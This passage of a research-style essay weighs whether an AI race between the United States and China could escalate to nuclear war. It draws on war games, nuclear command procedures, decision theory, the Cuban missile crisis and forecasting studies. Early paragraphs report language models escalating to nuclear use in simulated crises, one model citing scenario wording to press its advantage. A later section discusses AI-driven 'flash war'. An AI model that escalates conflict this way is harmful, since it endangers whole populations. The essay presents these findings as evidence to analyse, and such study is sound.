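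The press emphasized the 95% figure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes it as how often the models reached for the nuclear trigger, but it is the share of games in which either side did so at least once. The commentary also argues that no political leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine, and that AI has no data on real nuclear wars to learn from. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make such decisions. He thinks the models could be useful for studying crises once researchers know where they reason like people and where they don't.

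The study has larger problems as evidence about governments. No humans played, so the models can't be compared directly with them. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The scenarios also pushed the models to act. Some included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and Claude's reasoning cited that line as grounds for pressing its advantage. Models feel no fear, and their training data includes a great deal of Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The 95% figure is therefore very weak evidence of what a president would do.

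GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and the median of its highest moves was only a little above nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, that median rose to just above the level of strategic nuclear threats, and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters of its matches. All three cases of full strategic war came in games with deadlines. Payne notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't entirely separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The pattern still matches what bargaining theory would predict for a state that thinks it has one last chance, and it may be worth testing with human players.

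### Games about the AI race

Several groups have made games about the AI race. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as government leaders and technology executives while AI advances. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games over four years and conclude that AI races are destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This directly supports premise 2, that the laggard would use force, but only weakly, because "sometimes" could mean two games or twenty and the conclusions rest on the experience of the people who ran the games.

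In 2025 RAND ran exercises that put the United States behind China in AI. In six sessions, former officials, outside experts and RAND analysts played the president's most senior security advisers. They learned that a Chinese AI was rapidly closing the security holes that American spies had been using to read Chinese networks. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access while they still had it, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". The players knew little about what the Chinese AI could do and could not be sure that China was behind the cyberattacks that followed.

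RAND reported that in an earlier exercise, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first also wanted a more aggressive response. Players therefore behaved roughly as the theory of preventive war predicts, and they did so on poor information. But players in the 2025 sessions favoured sabotage and theft, and they all played American officials, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would retaliate.

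A newer RAND game, Breakwater, covers the AI rivalry as a whole. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions the game is meant to answer, including when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they will take. RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Later runs could vary how soon players expect AGI while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. That would test whether a shorter deadline makes people more willing to attack, which Payne's tournament could only suggest.

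## How leaders, organisations and secrecy shape a nuclear decision

In the CSIS games about Taiwan, China teams facing similar defeats split over whether to use nuclear weapons. Real governments would probably differ as much, because their launch procedures, officials and leaders' fears vary. Most of these details are secret, so each side has to guess how the other would decide.

### Who can order a launch

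In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader appears to hold the authority to order nuclear use, according to Wellerstein (2020). Outsiders know most about the American procedure, which Knight-Boyle describes in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Satellites would detect the heat of a missile launch almost instantly, and officers would bring senior advisers and then the president into a secure call. The president would have less than ten minutes to decide. To order a strike, he would choose from a short list of prepared options and read out a code to prove his identity. The command centre could send the order within a minute. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after receiving it and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody could recall them.

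The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. He can ask senior officers for advice, but they must then transmit his order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers should refuse an illegal order, but a few refusals might not stop the launch, because any two of the five crews in a squadron can fire its 50 land-based missiles.

The ten-minute limit applies only when missiles seem to be on their way. A president considering an attack on a rival's AI programme could take days to decide. Advisers would have time to object, though none could veto the order. The country under attack might still have only minutes to respond.

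In Russia the president decides, but he prepares the authorisation with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, could not establish whether those two only confirm that the order is genuine or could block it by withholding their codes. If they can block it, a Russian president who wanted to gamble on nuclear use would need both to cooperate.

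China's orders come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Lewis and Tertrais thought the decision was probably Xi's alone, although he might consult the Communist Party's top committee if time allowed. The commission had seven members when they wrote. Purges had cut it to two, including Xi, by January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. Outsiders know of no procedure for passing on launch authority if Xi were killed or cut off.

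### Delegation and automatic retaliation

A government that fears losing its leader in a first strike can let commanders launch without the leader's order. President Truman insisted on deciding personally because he wanted to prevent nuclear use. Eisenhower, who worried about surprise attack, gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him in time. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

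American standing orders from 1957 to 1968 went further, calling for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which country had attacked. President Johnson changed the orders in 1968 after all the senior advisers at the meeting recommended it. The United States gradually withdrew the other permissions, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992.

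Russia's Perimeter system is only partly automatic. Someone must first switch it on. It must then detect nuclear explosions on Russian soil and lose contact with the political and military leadership. Even then, officers on duty give the launch order, which rockets broadcast to the nuclear forces. Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, called Dead Hand, but rejected it, according to the journalist David Hoffman in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

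Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts it can wait to see whether a warning is real. But Moscow kept it secret so the Americans wouldn't try to disable it, which meant it couldn't deter anyone.

China has preferred to keep tight control of its nuclear weapons even if this somewhat weakens its ability to retaliate, as the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* explains. That policy makes an unauthorised launch less likely. It would be harder to maintain if Beijing thought that American AI could soon find and kill its leaders, because China would then have to delegate launch authority, automate retaliation or accept that it might never retaliate.

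### Three explanations of one decision

In *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison explained government decisions as the choices of a single rational actor, the output of organisations following routines, or the result of bargaining among officials. Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company's AI is designing its own successors with almost no human help.

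If China acts like a single person, it compares the likely results of waiting, negotiating, sabotaging and going to war, much as the laggard does in the earlier worked examples. It also tends to see the United States as a single actor, so it treats the company's progress as Washington's decision.

Organisational routines affect what the leadership hears and what it can do. An intelligence service organised to count hardware may not report other signs of AI progress. When the leadership asks for options, the armed forces offer the plans they already have, perhaps a blockade of Taiwan or an attack on American satellites, because nobody has rehearsed stopping an intelligence explosion. An order to "take precautions" might lead missile units to carry out their standard alert drill, which could include fitting warheads to missiles. American satellites might detect this, and analysts might interpret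 it as preparation for a strike.

Officials also have their own interests. The head of China's AI programme might play down the American lead to avoid blame, or exaggerate it to get more money. Commanders of cyber forces might recommend sabotage because they would carry it out, while economic officials might warn about lost trade. The compromise could be a small cyberattack and a higher nuclear alert, a combination that perhaps none of them wanted. It would provoke Washington without delaying American AI for long.

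The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that accounts like Allison's make leaders look too weak, because a president chooses his senior officials and can overrule them on anything he cares about. This objection applies even more to Xi, who has removed most of his senior commanders. But even a ruler who can overrule everybody depends on other people's reports, and he can't order an operation that nobody has prepared.

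### Risk, fear and bad news

Leaders may take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although it would cost them more on average. Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

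Prospect theory changes the earlier calculation of critical risk, which counted nuclear war as a loss of 100 and yielding as a loss of 5, or 80 if it meant subjugation. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss of x feels like x^0.88, times a constant that cancels out when two losses are compared. Subjugation then feels about 82% as bad as nuclear war. People also treat a 93% chance of a loss as if it were only about 82%, so a leader facing subjugation would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 93%.

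| How the leader judges the choice | Highest risk if yielding costs 5 | Highest risk if yielding costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| By average outcome | 5% | 80% |
| As a loss from the state's present position | 2.5% | 93% |
| As a chance to improve on a defeat already accepted | 0.7% | 63% |

In the last row, the leader has already accepted the defeat, so fighting on could bring either a gain or a further loss. The outcomes are the same as in the row above, but the leader will take much less risk. A ruler who adapted slowly to second place might accept terms that he would have fought over if he had learned of his weakness in a single briefing. Prospect theory also implies more caution in ordinary disputes, because leaders give a lot of weight to even a small chance of nuclear war.

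These percentages are only illustrations. The 1992 estimates came from 25 graduate students choosing between imaginary sums of money, and nobody has tested them on leaders facing nuclear war. However, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues reported in 2018 that framing strongly affected the risks that elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel would take. Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain President Carter's risky attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. But a historian who already knows that a leader gambled can usually find a reference point that makes the gamble fit, so such cases are weak tests of the theory.

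A leader may also fear losing power or being killed, and Goemans's work suggests why such a leader might risk the whole country. The effect of honour is harder to calculate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a leader might endure a great deal of harm without escalating, then react violently to a minor provocation that offends their sense of honour. A public boast by an American official that China had lost for good could matter more in Beijing than another month of AI progress.

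Advisers may hide facts that would help a leader judge the risk. The Strategist's *With purge, Xi's military control rises* (2026) warns that Xi could become increasingly cut off from professional military advice, which would make miscalculation more likely. Frightened officials might encourage a war by assuring Xi that an attack would work. Or they might assure him that China was keeping up in AI and had no need to attack, which would postpone a war but could leave him to discover suddenly and late that China had fallen behind.

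### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how little leaders can know about the war they are risking. On 19 September, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because although it could gain a lot, the risk was much bigger than it usually took. By then the first missiles had already arrived. American officials had restricted spy flights over the island after incidents elsewhere, and no plane photographed the missile sites until 14 October.

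Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later argued that his analysts had understood Soviet interests correctly and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had blundered. He had a point, since Khrushchev had to remove the missiles within weeks. Khrushchev was also acting on bad advice from a Soviet delegation, which had returned from Cuba saying that palm trees would hide the missiles. But an estimate that assumes a rival won't make mistakes is unlikely to warn leaders when the rival is about to make one.

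Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and kept the discovery secret for six days. Most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes, which would have killed Soviet soldiers, but by the time he spoke to the public on 22 October he had chosen a naval blockade. Secrecy gave him time to change his mind, and he would not have had that time if missiles had already been launched.

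During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. The Soviet troops had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads, many of them meant for use against an invasion. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, learned about these warheads only in 1992. Khrushchev had considered letting the Soviet commander in Cuba use them if he lost contact with Moscow, but during the crisis forbade him to use them without permission. Advisers who recommended an invasion did not know that American troops might face a nuclear attack when they landed.

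On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers thought Moscow had escalated deliberately. They had agreed beforehand to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down. Kennedy held back, but a different president might have followed the plan.

The same day, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The American crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. By this account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine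 surfaced.

Historians can't confirm Orlov's story, which he told decades later and which other officers from the submarine force have questioned. Arkhipov himself described a different danger in 1997. He said that after B-59 surfaced, American aircraft fired past it and blinded the officers on the bridge with searchlights, so the captain could easily have thought he was under attack. It is also unclear how close anyone came to firing. The popular claim that Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence, but both accounts describe tired officers who could have mistaken a signal for an attack.

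Secrecy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and only a few of his advisers knew. A public trade would have been harder for him. A leader in an AI race might likewise accept limits on a project if the deal were secret and nobody could present it as a surrender, but the side that was behind would find secret limits harder to verify.

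### Less time and more machine advice

Hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around defences, could shorten the time for such decisions, though by less than AI Frontiers suggests, at least for the United States. It argues that they could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten, but the US president already has less than ten minutes, and satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider. Officers would, however, have less time to confirm where the glider was going. Leaders under this kind of stress also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and some of the most dangerous ideas Kennedy's advisers heard came in the first few days.

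AI could help by detecting attacks sooner or improving communications. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accepts that AI can improve strategic warning but says it will probably also bring new vulnerabilities. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders will rely too much on systems that an enemy can manipulate or that overlook things people grasp intuitively. They cite Payne's argument that an AI built to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes that officials avoided in the Cuban crisis. For example, it might have concluded that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2 and recommended the planned retaliation.

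Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, describes the extreme case as a "flash war". In the 2010 stock market "flash crash", trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Brundage fears that military systems could do the same. One side's AI might treat a cyber intrusion as the start of an attack and respond, the other side's AI might respond to that, and both might do serious damage before anyone understood why. This could also happen with people in charge if they approved each recommendation without time to check it.

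A flash war could start with conventional weapons and cyberattacks, and would become nuclear only if someone decided to launch nuclear weapons or had automated that decision. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have committed themselves to human control in some form, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States has pledged to keep a person involved in both "informing and executing" the president's decision. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would still allow AI to write the warning and recommend the response. The governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to enforce their commitments.

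A better reason to expect people to keep the final decision is that leaders won't want to give it up, as a commentary in AI Frontiers argues. A ruler who purges generals for disloyalty is unlikely to hand control of his nuclear arsenal to a machine. Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear targeting, since most targets are large and planners choose them in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military that found none for nuclear decisions, though a secret project might not appear in published requests.

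This argument is convincing for a leader who expects to survive long enough to decide, but weaker for one who expects to die in the first strike. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. In 2022, North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has built a machine to do this or would rely on officers with standing orders.

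### What the companies know

In the United States, private companies hold much of the knowledge a president would need to judge an AI race. In the Perry World House volume, Kreps writes that companies lead the most advanced development and may have different timetables and incentives from the government's. Brundage expects government agencies to get most of their best systems from these companies. A laboratory might know for weeks that its newest model had automated an important part of AI research before the president's advisers understood what that meant.

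A president might sincerely assure Xi that no American project was close to superintelligence and be wrong. A company could also speed up its work to beat a competitor while diplomats were promising restraint. Kreps warns that such corporate missteps could cause an escalation no government had chosen. Beijing would probably find it hard to believe that Washington hadn't known about a breakthrough, especially if Chinese spies inside the company had reported it first.

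## How well such decisions can be forecast

Before a leading state pushed ahead with superintelligence, it would want to know how its rival would react. Premise 4 is that outsiders can't predict this, but some parts of the reaction are easier to predict than others. An analyst might rightly expect China to do something about an American project that was months from superintelligence, yet have no idea whether it would hack the laboratory, blockade Taiwan or use a nuclear weapon. A more cautious analyst would give probabilities instead. These are useful if calibrated, meaning that events the analyst calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time.

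### The attacks of 1973 and 2022

In the autumn of 1973, Israel watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies mass along its front lines, but on 5 October its military intelligence still called war unlikely. The two armies attacked the next day. Israeli analysts had reasoned that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. They were right that Egypt was too weak to defeat Israel. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to get his army across the Suez Canal and force negotiations, which required only a limited success.

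An earlier alarm had made the warnings easier to dismiss. Israel had prepared for an attack in the spring of 1973, at considerable cost, and none came. The preparations might have deterred Egypt, or Egypt might not have been planning to attack then. Warnings of war are hard to score because a government that believes one may prevent the war and so make the warning look wrong.

The United States did much better at forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It told its allies for months that Russia was preparing to invade, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later. French intelligence had doubted the warnings. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, explained afterwards that the French had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm and that Putin had other options.

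The French correctly expected that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses, but they wrongly concluded that Putin would not invade. American officials predicted the invasion but misjudged how the war would go. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. A forecast of nuclear war over AI would have to be right about both the decision to attack and the course of the war that followed.

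Israeli and French analysts made much the same mistake as the Americans who judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles in Cuba. All of them decided that a move would be unwise and concluded that the other government wouldn't make it. Anyone who argues that China won't attack American data centres because the attack would fail is using the same reasoning. The conclusion may still be right, since governments avoid far more foolish wars than they start.

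Washington also had evidence in 2022 that it might not have in an AI race. Russia had to move well over 100,000 troops towards Ukraine's border, where satellites could photograph them, and it had war plans that spies could steal. A government that meant to sabotage a rival's computers wouldn't need such a build-up, and spies couldn't discover a decision about the rival's AI that its leaders hadn't yet made.

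### How far ahead forecasters can see

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts to check later. By 2003 he had about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Events that they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts beat random guessing, but even in their own fields they struggled to do better than specialists from other fields, and on matters such as changes of leader they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates. Most of the forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and accuracy fell as the time range grew.

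Some people do much better. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues won the forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Their team gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, and its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases, according to their paper *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019). *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that training in how to reason about probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, stayed accurate year after year. They could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

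These tournaments mostly covered events less than a year away. That might be long enough for the last months of an AI race, but forecasters would have few past cases to compare such a race with. Mellers and colleagues point out that even Russia's possible use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine had only loose precedents, such as the Cuban missile crisis.

Some developments are predictable decades ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), by Tetlock and his co-authors, checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. It measured how often a forecaster would rate a case that happened as more likely than one that didn't, so guessing scores 50%. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 97% at 25 years and generalists 89%. On borders, scores fell from 86% at five years to 75% at 25. Nuclear acquisition is probably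 easier to forecast because a country needs a few well-defined things to get the bomb, mainly the technology and a motive, while borders change for many different reasons.

Knowing which states have the means and motive would also help an outsider list those that might attack a rival's AI programme. Whether one of them did would depend on more varied causes, such as a leader's mood or a false report. Even the nuclear specialists, on average, gave Iran a 52% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the specialists' advantage would have vanished if Iran had done so and its neighbours had followed. Their study also had few forecasters, who worked in a hurry.

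Nuclear powers have clashed directly too few times for anyone to show that a probability of nuclear use is calibrated. The evidence would favour a forecast of 1% per clash over one of 5% by 20 to one only after about 73 clashes in a row without nuclear use.

### What AI forecasters could add

AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). By July several had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

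Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answered the same questions over the same months.

But the cup covers only four months, and its questions were about things like oil prices and laws on data centres. Capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, than on ordinary ones. Researchers expect gradual improvement. "If the United States is months from superintelligence, will China attack?" is a conditional question, and its condition has never occurred.

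Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, argues that even a superintelligence couldn't predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, or whether such a war would go nuclear. The AI would lack most of the information it needed, and the outcome could depend on tiny interactions that nobody can observe and that multiply the further ahead the forecast goes. He compares the task to predicting next week's winning lottery number. A general could also choose where to attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could know the choice until the order went out.

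The superintelligence could offer probabilities instead, but Fearon argues that nobody could test these either, just as nobody could test its simulations of a first strike. His argument is convincing for wars that are years away but weaker for the final days before an attack, when leaders have made plans and units have begun to move. Similarly, weather forecasts are usually good for the next day but become useless about 15 days ahead.

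Leo Keay replies in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that prediction is the wrong standard, and that AI is more useful for mapping the paths a crisis could take. He ran hundreds of simulations with language models, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the regional war but its survival as a state was not yet in question. Nuclear use usually stayed limited.

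Leaders could use a map like this to spot a danger they had missed. But, as with the war games, the share of simulations that go nuclear isn't the probability of nuclear war. Keay gave the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, so their results probably repeat some of the mistakes in that material.

### Numerical estimates of nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. It covered 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on their answers. The table compares their median estimates with those from three earlier surveys.

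| Survey | Event | Experts | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 30% (non-experts) |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | None |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% (superforecasters) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 1% (superforecasters) |

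In the 2024 survey, the experts' estimate was five times the superforecasters', and a sample of the American public gave 10%. Past accuracy is not enough to decide which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The event given a 20% chance in 2005 did not happen, but that would be the result 80% of the time even if the forecast was right.

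All of these figures include wars that have nothing to do with AI. In the 2024 survey, experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including the one between the United States and China. An even split would give that rivalry about 1 percentage point of the experts' 5%. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the overall risk.

Easier detection of missile submarines, by contrast, left the median respondent's estimate unchanged. That counts somewhat against premise 1, which depends heavily on whether submarines can still hide. But respondents may have imagined a modest improvement in detection rather than one large enough to let one side disarm the other.

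Experts disagree much more when they estimate each step of an escalation. At three workshops in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment gave 36 people imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to higher ones, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. In one scenario involving China, the implied chance that the crisis would go that far was roughly one in 11 based on one participant's estimates and less than one in a hundred billion billion based on another's.

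Most participants gave one route to all-out war far more weight than the others, but they disagreed about which one, naming at least five in every scenario. Their field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the first regional use than to continue to American nuclear use, and that an attack on an American state was even less likely. So most of them rejected the pessimistic version of premise 3. Given how much they disagreed about everything else, this is only weak evidence that they were right.

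### Why multiplying the steps says little

A full nuclear war over AI requires at least four steps. The side that is behind in AI must expect to be subjugated, it must attack, the fighting must lead to nuclear use, and nuclear use must grow into full nuclear war. A reasonable person could give each step any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Probability of each step | Probability of full nuclear war |
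|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16% |
| 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.65 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 41% |

The highest result is 256 times the lowest. If someone's errors on the four steps were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the result would be between roughly 1% and 16% about nine times in ten. But a person who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the others. Delaney's 25% for MAIM also depends heavily on its inputs, since changing each of his three numbers by 0.2 gives results from 8% to 58%.

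The number of steps also affects the answer. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 11%, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps without raising the probability of each one. A single chain leaves out other routes to the same war, such as an attack by the leader or a crisis over Taiwan. The exercise is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one gives the third step, nuclear use, a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8, they can confine their argument to that step.

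### What follows if nobody can predict the reaction

Premise 4 is mostly true, but it doesn't make war likely. It undermines confident predictions either that the losing side will attack or that deterrence will hold.

A government that can't tell which estimate is right still has to decide what to do. Suppose its leader thinks the chance of nuclear war is either 0.16% or 41%, with even odds on each. The leader should then act as if the chance were about 21%, the average of the two, which comes almost entirely from the higher estimate. The leader in the earlier example would rather pause the country's AI programme than accept a risk above 10%, and so would pause even if the higher estimate had only one chance in four of being right.

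Unpredictability can deter. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in early 2025 that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious, and that such fears had made America more reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Fearon adds that states may come to doubt their own forces because they can't be sure nobody has hacked them. He thinks this doubt could be a mild force for peace if both sides had it.

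Uncertainty would restrain a laggard less than a government that can live with its present situation, because a government that expects ruin may treat uncertainty as a reason for hope. In July 1914, Bethmann didn't know whether Austria's war with Serbia would stay small, and he took the risk. A Chinese leader who couldn't predict how the United States would respond to an attack might hope that it wouldn't respond at all.

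One can use a model to argue that the laggard will attack and also hold that nobody can predict its reaction, if the model describes a tendency. Tetlock and colleagues make a comparison with engineers, who can say how the risk of a house sliding down a hill depends on the slope and the soil without knowing when it will slide. Likewise, the model of Amadori and colleagues can be right that a laggard facing permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack, even if outsiders can't tell whether the laggard believes it faces such a defeat or what it would do.

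Leaders' unpredictability weakens forecasts that they will attack as well as forecasts that they will be deterred. Someone who argues that deterrence is unreliable because leaders are unpredictable can't also assume that those leaders will attack as a model predicts.

Premises 2 and 4 also support each other. A leader who could foresee the attack would probably pause, as in the earlier example, so the attack the model predicts is most likely when the leader doesn't expect it or wrongly thinks the war will stay small.
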